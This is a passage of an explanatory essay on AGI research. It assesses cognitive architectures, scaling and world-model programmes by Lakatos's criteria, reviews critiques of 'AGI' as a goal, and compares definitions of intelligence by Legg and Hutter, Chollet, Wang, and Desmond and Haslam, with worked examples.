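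The projects have different theories, however. Some researchers copy the structure of the brain, others reproduce human behaviour or a set of cognitive functions, and others look for a general principle of rationality. Wang warns that the best way to reach one of these objectives is usually a poor way to reach another. The researchers' shared view of intelligence as a many-sided whole is too vague to yield a prediction. The community therefore contains several research programmes rather than one.

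Wang's own system, NARS, has a clear hard core. It combines his view that intelligence means adapting without enough knowledge or resources with the assumption that a single reasoning mechanism can account for learning, planning and much else. He plans to develop NARS in four stages, each time giving it a more expressive language and more rules of inference, then adjusting its memory and control to match. NARS has not yet had a success comparable to Halley's prediction of a comet's return, by doing something that Wang's theory predicted and rival researchers thought it could not do.

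OpenCog's designers made the bolder prediction that their design, once fully implemented and tested on a reasonably large network of computers, would reach human-level general intelligence and eventually exceed it. They started with simple characters in virtual worlds and a small humanoid robot, and Goertzel and his colleagues have since been rebuilding the system as OpenCog Hyperon. Because the prediction applies only to a full implementation, the designers can blame any disappointing result on the parts they have not finished. That is a fair excuse for a while, but no result can count against the hard core until somebody completes the system.

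Soar, an older architecture, illustrates a change in the protective belt. Its designers treat intelligence as an approximation to an ideal in which a system uses everything it knows on every task. For many years they also tried to minimize the number of separate mechanisms, and up to its eighth version Soar had only one way to learn. They later kept the ideal but dropped the minimalism, adding several ways to learn, including from rewards and from remembered episodes, because they wanted Soar to capture all available knowledge without disrupting its work. Lakatos would count this as progress only if the new mechanisms led the designers to predict something surprising, and not if they only fixed a known shortcoming.

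The Cyc team held that a general AI would need vast amounts of common sense, and expected to encode at least a million facts in a formal language. They were right that the knowledge was necessary, but language models have since learned much of it from ordinary text, which nobody working from Cyc's assumptions had reason to expect.

ACT-R, another architecture on Wang's list, is the closest to ordinary science. Researchers use it to model people doing particular tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or controlling an aircraft, and then compare the models' results with those of real people. These predictions can turn out wrong. But they are about human minds, so ACT-R could be a progressive programme in psychology without bringing AGI any closer.

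None of these projects has so far been progressive as a route to AGI. Most of them can't fairly be called "degenerating" either, because their designers made few predictions definite enough to fail. Youth is a weaker excuse twenty years after the workshop, but small teams with little computing power also have few chances to produce surprising results. Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades before there was enough data and hardware to show what the networks could do.

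### Scaling general models

The large laboratories bet on a different hard core, which is that a general learning method will produce general abilities if developers apply it to broad enough data with enough computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave part of this idea a mathematical form in 2020. They measured a language model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts text, and found that loss *L* falls steadily as the number *N* of adjustable values in the network grows:

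*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by roughly 5% if the developers also have enough data and train for long enough.

Regularities like this one let developers make predictions about models they have not yet built. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. This was the right kind of prediction, because it was numerical and could easily have been wrong.

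A lower loss is not the same as general intelligence, and the formula does not predict which abilities will appear at which size. Some of the most striking abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the user's request, surprised many researchers. Lakatos gave theories credit for surprising facts they had predicted, not for those found by accident. Still, the proponents of scaling did predict in broad terms that size and data would produce wide-ranging abilities, when most researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, expected that something extra would be necessary. The proponents were right about far more than their rivals had thought possible.

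Their hard core has since become more difficult to identify. The AAAI respondents were judging the approaches current in early 2025. Since then, developers have relied more on training models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, and on software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. Such software can greatly affect results. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

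A sceptic could take this as evidence that size was never enough. A proponent could reply that the hard core was about general methods that improve with computing power, and that the extra software belongs to the protective belt. The proponent's version is easier to defend but predicts less, and if it widens to cover whatever the large laboratories do next, no result could count against it. Scaling currently has a better record of successful and unexpected predictions than any cognitive architecture, though its proponents are much better at forecasting performance than at explaining it.

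### World models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the laboratories have the wrong hard core. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his startup, AMI Labs. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, including what will follow from a given action. An agent with a good one can test a plan in simulation before acting on it.

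In a talk in Paris, transcribed on the blog Language Log under the title *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that an intelligent system needs to learn its world model from sensory input such as video, have a consistent memory, and plan its actions to fulfil an objective. He also claims that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes his argument that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest language model has through text, and that blind children get theirs through touch. The comparison is good evidence that children have a rich source of knowledge besides text, but it doesn't establish that text could never replace it.

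The negative claim has also become hard to test, because the leading models no longer work with text alone. GPT-4 accepted images in 2023. If a successor reaches human level in every respect, LeCun can argue that the images made the difference, and he might be right.

In October 2026 he added an exception, telling an audience in Seoul that current AI only replays humanity's accumulated knowledge except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). A month earlier, according to AGI Society, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The exception therefore looks like a change to the protective belt to accommodate a result that didn't fit his claim.

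LeCun's exception for mathematics and software could still be a good repair to his theory. A machine can check many of its answers in those fields without dealing with the physical world, so he could consistently expect language models to do well there and badly elsewhere. His programme would be progressing in Lakatos's sense if he used the exception to predict which tasks language models will keep failing. It would be degenerating if he only added another exception whenever they succeeded at something.

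LeCun also said in Seoul that robots will need a completely new kind of AI that predicts the next action, as people do, so that they can do things nobody trained them to do. If a robot with such a system could find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen and cook dinner when robots controlled by language models could not, that would be the sort of surprise Lakatos had in mind. AMI Labs is new, so for now its programme deserves the leniency Lakatos recommended for young programmes.

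Other groups besides LeCun's are working on world models. 商傳媒 lists Google DeepMind's Genie project, OpenAI's work on video-generation models, and a team at Meta. Fortune (2026) describes Overworld, a small Rhode Island company whose game worlds change as a character moves through them, and Causal Labs, which is building models to predict the weather. This interest makes world-model research look active, but it may make it harder for LeCun to claim the credit. If OpenAI gets a good world model by scaling up a video generator, proponents of scaling will have predicted the result too.

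### Changing definitions

Some critics apply Lakatos's criteria to AGI research as a whole and conclude that it is degenerating. Their evidence is that the definition of "AGI" has kept changing. On their account, the term first meant human-level ability in every area, measured by the Turing test. When language models could hold a conversation but still reasoned badly, researchers decided that the test had never been good enough. When models did well on benchmarks but disappointed the companies that bought them, researchers found fault with the benchmarks. Finally, some people adopted definitions that existing systems met. The critics see each change as an excuse made after the event, like the Marxists' explanation of Russia.

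Lakatos's criteria support only part of this argument, because he judged predictions, not definitions. Someone who promises AGI by a certain year and then redefines it to claim success is doing what Lakatos condemned. But a developer who correctly forecasts a model's performance has made a successful prediction, whatever people call the model.

The history also doesn't fit the critics' story very well, because definitions of AGI have changed in several directions and have not simply become easier to meet. The economic definition in OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, before there were any impressive chatbots, so it was not the late retreat that some critics describe. Gubrud had already set consciousness aside in 1997. Excluding physical tasks did make AGI easier to reach, as the critics would expect, but the growing use of "AGI" to mean superintelligence makes it much harder to reach.

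According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos also held, in his earlier writing on mathematics, that concepts start out ill-defined and become sharper during a long debate. His main example was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, counting the inner surface, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Either the formula is false or the hollow cube isn't the kind of solid it is about, and mathematicians could not settle which without working out what kind of solid they had meant.

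Lakatos thought that arguments of this sort could be very productive. He also described an evasive response, monster-barring, in which people redefine a term just to exclude an inconvenient example. Work on "AGI" includes both. Goertzel's distinction between how general a system is and how intelligent it is let people ask a better question. Adjusting a definition until today's systems pass, without proposing a new test, is closer to monster-barring.

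Critics' predictions can be judged in the same way. Some pointed out that leading models at first scored around 1% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and predicted that models would keep failing at truly unfamiliar problems. These critics now have to explain Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which don't fit that prediction. They may have an explanation, but they can no longer use the old scores as evidence.

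### Six traps

A different objection is that AGI is a bad goal for a whole field, whether or not anyone is making progress towards it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think the traps exist throughout AI research, and that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

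The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same term and assume they want the same thing. "Supercharging bad science" happens when the goal is so vague that nobody can say what an experiment tests. Researchers then present an engineering achievement as confirmation of a hypothesis, or an exploratory finding as one they had planned to test for. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a definition of intelligence as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health, since defining either one requires deciding which abilities are desirable.

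Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say a "goal lottery" occurs when people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. One of their examples is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which brings researchers money and reputation even when the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. Like the shortcuts that programmers call technical debt, the postponed decisions create more work later. Engineers also have trouble testing a product under standard conditions if its makers advertise it as suitable for any environment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found eight notions of generality in machine learning, ranging from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people.

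The last trap is "normalized exclusion". The people whom AI affects have little say in its goals, AI researchers ignore the work of specialists in other disciplines, and researchers without enormous computing resources can't take part in projects that depend on scale.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals instead of aiming for AGI, to pursue many goals by many methods, and to involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people.

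Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers could keep the goal and define it better. A team at Google DeepMind had tried this by sorting systems into levels of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such efforts may avoid some of the traps, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids them all. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it would unify the field, and that unifying the field conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "generality" have so much cultural significance that a careful definition won't stop people from projecting hopes and fears onto them.

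It is fairer to accuse press releases of creating an illusion of consensus than the AGI conferences, where researchers know they have no shared definition. Wang's introduction sets out the rival meanings of both "general" and "intelligence". The proposed replacement has a similar weakness, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle that disagreement through democratic deliberation, and one could propose the same for AGI.

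They are more persuasive when they argue for spreading computing power more evenly among different goals and approaches. They point out that researchers sidelined neural networks for decades for reasons that proved misguided. LeCun, Wang and the proponents of scaling make incompatible assumptions about where intelligence comes from. Scaling deserves a large share of the funding by Lakatos's standard, but the history of neural networks is a reason to fund other approaches too.

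### Economic interests

Hanna and Bender think the problem with AGI is more political than scientific. They call claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the current social contract. In their view, the idea makes it seem plausible that a program good at predicting words could run social services, do science on its own or solve climate change. It then becomes a reason to neglect other work, because nothing else seems to matter if a superintelligence is about to bring abundance. They cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said there was no need to worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI would solve climate change, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who predicted that AI will "crash wages" while making goods almost free.

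Hanna and Bender also point out that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, the infrastructure project announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed that year. They recommend asking anyone who talks about the promise or threat of AGI which social or political problems that person wants to hide.

That is a sensible question to ask a company, but the answer can't settle whether its research works. Drug companies profit from their drugs, and some of the drugs are effective. Lakatos made the value of a theory independent of the motives and beliefs of the people who hold it. The only honesty he required of them was to keep the record public. Money can seriously undermine that, because a company has reasons to publicise its successes and keep quiet about its failures.

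Part of the argument also assumes that a language model is good at only one thing. That was debatable in June 2025, when Hanna and Bender wrote, and is much less plausible now. But the worry about the social contract does not depend on this assumption. If AI could crash wages, people would have more reason to ask who benefits and who decides.

### Doing the work without the name

Hanna and Bender's suspicions are about people who use the term, but AMI Labs has rejected it. LeCun handles the company's long-term scientific direction and Alex LeBrun is its chief executive, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. 商傳媒 reports that LeBrun opposes the industry's use of "AGI" and says his company does not chase labels. LeCun had already dropped the term at Meta, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised. His team there called its work "advanced machine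 intelligence", or AMI.

The 商傳媒 report quotes an unnamed researcher as saying that everyone imagines something different when they hear "AGI", and that for venture capitalists it means anything that gets a company they have invested in valued at $10 billion. But the report suggests that LeBrun's position may itself be a strategy for presenting AMI Labs as the science-first alternative. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the term as well as to use it.

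AMI Labs is trying to build systems that perceive, remember, predict and plan, and that can handle tasks they weren't trained for. The project would fit easily in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, but a measure of AGI research based on uses of the phrase would miss it.

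## What intelligence is taken to be

A team can drop the term "AGI", as LeCun's has, but it still needs some idea of what it is trying to build. People who define intelligence disagree over whether to judge a system by what it achieves, how efficiently it learns or how it copes when it knows too little. Some deny that intelligence is a property of the system.

Most of these proposals are what Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, calls working definitions, which propose how to use a word in order to guide research. Wang borrows four criteria for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: it should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. A definition can do well on some and badly on others, and most of the objections to the definitions below concern a failure on one of the four.

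### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, gave the most mathematical definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common, concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into a formula.

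They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, so it works like a treat for a dog, and nobody has to explain the goal in words. Almost any game or problem can take this form. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

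Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the score. The agent, *π*, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the "reference machine".

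The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter need some weighting because there are infinitely many environments, and under the No Free Lunch theorem all agents would do equally well if every possible problem counted the same. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

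To see how the score works, suppose there are only three environments, adapted from games in Legg and Hutter's paper, and each has two buttons, A and B. The available prize is 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so no agent can win more than 1 in total.

In the coin game, the environment tosses two fair coins each turn. Pressing A bets on exactly one head, which comes up half the time, and pressing B bets on two heads, which come up a quarter of the time. In the alternation game, the agent wins whenever it presses a different button from the turn before, so it can't win on the first turn. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. If it presses A, it rests and earns a sixteenth of the prize. If it presses B, it climbs and earns nothing, but on the next turn it slides down and earns the full prize whichever button it presses.

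One agent, Stay, always presses A. The other, Switch, presses B, A, B, A and so on. In the coin game, Stay can expect to win half of the prize money, or 1/2. Switch makes the worse bet on the odd turns, when the prizes add up to 2/3, and the better bet on the even turns, when they add up to 1/3, so it can expect 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In the alternation game, Stay wins nothing, and Switch wins every prize after the first, a total of 1/2. In the slide game, Stay collects 1/16, and Switch collects the prizes on the even turns, which total 1/3. If the shortest programs for the games were 3, 4 and 5 bits long (real ones would be much longer), the figures would be:

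| Game | *K* | Weight | Stay's expected reward | Switch's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Alternation | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

Υ(Stay) = 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 0 + 1/32 × 1/16 ≈ 0.064

Υ(Switch) = 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/16 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/3 ≈ 0.083

Switch counts as more intelligent, although it ignores everything that happens to it. Over the full range of environments, an agent that learned from its rewards would have many chances to overtake it. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that tracks which actions have brought rewards, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another at random. They rank the learner higher because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

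Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program would require knowing which of the shorter candidates ever stop running, which is the halting problem again. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather have a clean definition and keep improving the tests.

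Others have tried to build such tests. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a prototype and used it to compare several artificial agents. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a different design, the "anytime test", in 2010. They replaced *K* with a measure of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Their test would begin with simple environments, then move to harder ones when the agent did well and easier ones when it did badly. The tester could stop at any time and have an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran. These proposals largely solve the problem that the score can't be calculated, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

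That choice can reverse the agents' ranking without any change in what they do. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable machine. But the weights depend on *K* exponentially, so even three bits change a weight by a factor of eight. If the alternation and slide games took 7 and 8 bits on another machine, while the coin game still took 3, Stay would score higher than Switch, at about 0.063 to 0.047.

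In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the choice of weights for environments can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close to the top score as one likes. It can also bring AIXI, which is supposed to be the ideal agent, close to zero. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action sends it to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever they do afterwards.

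Nobody has managed to define a natural reference machine, which makes it hard to exclude such weights as perverse. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their own machines are unnatural. Markus Müller (not the philosopher Vincent Müller) made a serious attempt to define a natural one and proved that his method had no solution. It also doesn't help to compare only pairs in which one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no such pair exists, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

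The formula therefore doesn't provide a single objective ranking, but it is still useful for specifying precisely what remains to be decided, namely which environments matter and how much. Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor to decide this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

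The formula also leaves out the resources an agent uses. AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Legg and Hutter defend the omission by saying that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, explicit or not, and that few people would call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

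For the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, what a system spends is central. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition is relative to a scope, meaning the range of tasks under consideration, and it takes account of three other things. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task. Experience is what it meets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system's priors and experience have prepared it for. In a simplified form, the credit for one task is

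skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the weighted average of this credit over all the tasks in the scope. Only knowledge that bears on the task counts in the bottom line, so a chess beginner loses no credit for knowing French.

Chollet put priors and experience in the definition because a developer can use either to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. Programmers can write down what experts know, as they did for Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of practice. According to The Next Web (2020), OpenAI's networks for the video game Dota needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play to reach a professional level. They could handle only some of the game's characters, and their performance dropped suddenly when the rules changed slightly. A person who reached the same level after ten years would have practised 4,500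 times less. A test of skill alone would score the two equally, but Chollet would rate the person as far more intelligent, even after allowing for what people know about moving objects and opponents before they first play.

Chollet treats intelligence as the process that produces skill. Yuri Gurevich discusses this definition in his dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). He likes it but doubts that it covers everything in the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence". He finds it easier to accept that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. A physicist who learns slowly but thinks deeply would be hard to account for under Chollet's definition.

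Measuring intelligence is harder still, because Chollet's formal version uses the same mathematics of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Researchers have to choose a resource they can count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of games with that name, lists data, time, computation and risk as things an intelligent system should economise on, then reduces them all to the number of actions a system needs to solve a game it has never seen. A system beats the benchmark if its efficiency, averaged over all the private games, is at least that of people playing them for the first time.

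Counting moves is fair to people and machines alike, but it ignores how much computation a system uses between moves. A system could run a data centre for a week before each move without affecting its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Ranking systems by moves could therefore give a different order from ranking them by cost, and Chollet's definition alone doesn't determine which ranking to use.

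A more common complaint, made in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that the ARC benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's supporters can reply, as Legg and Hutter did, that this is a fault in the test and not in the definition, and each new version of ARC has used different or harder tasks. But the complaint also applies to the definition unless someone specifies its scope. An efficient learner of grid puzzles might be an inefficient learner of languages, and the formula can average the two only after someone decides how much each should count, which is the same problem Legg and Hutter had with weighting environments.

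### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang also thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, but he defines intelligence by the conditions under which a system works. For him, intelligence is the ability of a system that processes information to adapt to its environment when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources".

Insufficient knowledge means that the system has no procedure that is sure to solve its problem, and insufficient resources means that it lacks the time or memory to run one. Wang breaks this down into three requirements. The system must be finite, so it has to manage its time and memory. It must work in real time, because new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. And it must be open, with no restriction on what people may tell it or ask of it, as long as it can take in the message.

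Adaptation means using past experience to prepare for the future. Wang counts only what a single system learns in its lifetime, which excludes evolution. He also counts attempts that fail. If a traveller goes to the platform her train left from yesterday, but today it leaves from another, she has still adapted because her choice was reasonable given her experience.

The opposite of intelligence is therefore a fixed ability rather than failure. Wang calls this ability instinct in animals and computation in computers. Instinct often works better than intelligence. A fixed routine is simpler and faster in an environment that never changes, and neither routine nor intelligence helps in a completely chaotic one. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but not too quickly.

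The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's article in 2020. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, offered two kinds of counterexample to Wang's definition. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many back-up methods that it rarely runs short. Honeybees come close when they navigate, because they use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a record of their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" is brilliant at something difficult but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer of great symphonies who can't reliably get dressed. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could find food or build a shelter without the help of our culture. They suggest that the definition should take some account of the difficulty of the tasks a system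 can solve.

Wang had partly anticipated the example of the bee. His assumption concerns a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system may have all it needs for some tasks. Crosby and Shevlin reply that one can imagine an expert with ample resources in *every* domain. But no finite system that is open to new tasks could have such resources for long, so Wang can treat this expert as an idealisation. He can also say that the composer adapts very well in music, where nobody has a procedure that is sure to produce a great symphony. The remaining objection is that people ordinarily call someone intelligent partly for what she can already do, not only for how she would manage if she couldn't.

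In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, argued that Wang's definition doesn't stand alone, because a reader needs Wang's two and a half pages of explanation to know what "insufficient" means. He concluded that it fails Wang's own criterion of exactness, though he was happy to accept it as one definition among many. Wang already concedes part of this point in his article, where he holds that a concept about the real world can't have a completely formal definition. Although his wording is vague, it lets readers judge most actual systems fairly clearly, whereas Legg and Hutter's exact formula gives no definite ranking until someone chooses a machine.

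Rapaport objected to the contrast between intelligence and computation. AI researchers have always used heuristics, methods that find a good enough answer when the best one is out of reach, and a heuristic is itself an algorithm. Wang accepts that his system, NARS, runs on algorithms, but only at the level of single steps. NARS's path through a problem depends on its whole history, so it may never take the same path twice. This seems to describe NARS's behavior correctly, but it is a weak way to distinguish intelligence from computation. If an engineer restored NARS to an earlier state and gave it the same inputs at the same moments, it would presumably do the same again. Wang's definition works better if "computation" means following a fixed procedure for each type of problem.

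### Intelligence as the observer's judgement

Legg, Hutter, Chollet and Wang all assume that intelligence is a property of the system. The archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam deny this in *What is intelligent life?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon. They argue that "intelligence" is a label people attach to a mix of traits that helped their ancestors survive, such as planning, communicating, using tools and reading other people's intentions. These traits evolved at different times but now occur together in human beings, so anyone who noticed one of them in a neighbour could usually count on the rest, and noticing was useful.

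In Desmond and Haslam's account, the brain constantly predicts what will happen, and people see intelligence when somebody surprises them by solving a problem in a way their own model of the world did not predict. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. This surprised people who had thought spiders could not do it, though the spiders had been doing it all along. Surprise also wears off, which would explain the AI effect. Desmond and Haslam conclude that a search for AGI is misguided, because there is no reason to expect the traits that occur together in people to occur together in anything else.

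But surprise can't be all there is to intelligence. A grandmaster's friends aren't surprised when she beats them every time, yet they don't think she is any less intelligent. Desmond and Haslam also write that people are prone to "false positives" and "hallucinate intelligence" in slime moulds and squirrels, which implies that there is a fact about whether something is intelligent that people can get wrong.

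The essay's comparison of intelligence with a rainbow suggests a reply. A rainbow appears only to someone with the right kind of eyes who stands with the sun behind them and water droplets in front, yet who will see one isn't arbitrary. Similarly, a judgement of intelligence might depend on human expectations and still be mistaken, if the surprising behaviour came without the other traits that it signals in people. This is a good reply, but it concedes that whether a spider can plan a route or a machine can learn a new game is a fact about the spider or the machine, and that researchers can test for each trait separately. The essay argues more convincingly that one word covers many abilities than that those abilities exist only in the observer's judgement.

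### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly over systems that get impressive results by unimpressive methods, such as pocket calculators and chess engines. The philosopher Ned Block invented a more extreme example in 1981, as an objection to judging intelligence by conversation alone, as in the Turing test. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour, and the machine stores them all. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought that the machine obviously had no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers.

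The fourth case is the digger wasp *Sphex*. According to *What is Intelligence?*, a reference article on AlanTuring.net, the female brings food to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to check for intruders and then comes out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the food a few inches while she is inside, she carries it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. She can repeat this more than forty times in a row.

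| | Goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Efficient learning (Chollet) | Adaptation under scarcity (Wang) | Observer's judgement (Desmond and Haslam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very low | None | None | No longer, now that it surprises nobody |
| Chess engine like Deep Blue | Very low, below a simple learner | Almost none | None | Yes at first, then no |
| Block's machine | High, if its table covers enough environments | None | None | Yes, until someone looks inside |
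| *Sphex* wasp | Low | Almost none in this routine | None in this routine | Yes, until someone moves the food |

Everyone agrees that the calculator is at or near the bottom, although Legg and Hutter have to score it slightly above zero because some environments reward an agent whatever it does. A chess engine like Deep Blue is also fairly easy to judge. Later engines taught themselves by playing millions of games, and Chollet would give them some credit for that, reduced because they needed so much experience. Wang would ask whether such an engine keeps learning after release, because if it doesn't, its ability is fixed, however it was acquired.

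The definitions disagree most sharply about Block's machine, which looks up its responses in a table. Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on how an agent works inside, so a table that produces the same actions as a brain counts as equally intelligent. Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof. AIXI is not computable, but a program can store its actions for a fixed number of initial turns, and a long enough table scores arbitrarily close to AIXI. For Chollet, the table is pure prior knowledge, and a machine that learns nothing has no learning efficiency. Wang would add that the machine never lacks an answer and never changes, so it has nothing to adapt to and no means of adapting.

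This disagreement is about the word "intelligence." Block invented the machine and specified what it does and how, so no experiment could reveal anything more about it. People who want the word to mean the power to get results will say the machine has some intelligence, and those who want it to mean a way of getting results will say it has none.

In practice, no one could build a machine that converses by looking up whole conversations. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information. At that rate, there are about 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible passages of a thousand letters, which is only a few minutes of typed conversation. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a real machine that converses sensibly about anything must work some other way.

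This limits what critics of AI can conclude from Block's example. Agüera y Arcas, in an essay for Long Now, complains of critics who say a model can't be intelligent no matter what it does. Block's machine shows that good replies don't logically guarantee intelligence, if the word refers to how a system works. But if a machine of realistic size answers a wide range of new questions well, that is strong evidence that it generalises in some way, and generalising is close to what Chollet and Wang are looking for.

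The facts about the wasp are in doubt. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story in 2013 and found that experiments had given mixed results. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described the repetition in the nineteenth century, also met wasps that soon gave up the routine and dragged their prey straight in. If many wasps do that, Wang and Chollet should judge the wasp more intelligent, which they could do without changing their definitions. A rigid routine also reveals little about the rest of an animal's behaviour. Desmond and Haslam mention ground squirrels that disguise their scent by rubbing themselves with chewed rattlesnake skin, which looks clever. The squirrels also freeze in front of oncoming cars. That does not look clever, but freezing is a good way to avoid the predators they evolved with.

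Two researchers could agree on everything a future machine will be able to do and still disagree about whether it will be superintelligent, because they define intelligence differently. Wang points out that someone who defines it by the problems a system can solve should expect machines to become more intelligent than people, since the range of problems machines can solve keeps growing while the range people can solve stays roughly the same. Wang himself defines intelligence as a set of principles that people would have to understand before they could build them into a machine. A machine that followed those principles might solve far more problems than any person, but he would still consider its intelligence the same kind as ours, and he sees no use for the term "superintelligence".

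## Whether human intelligence is general

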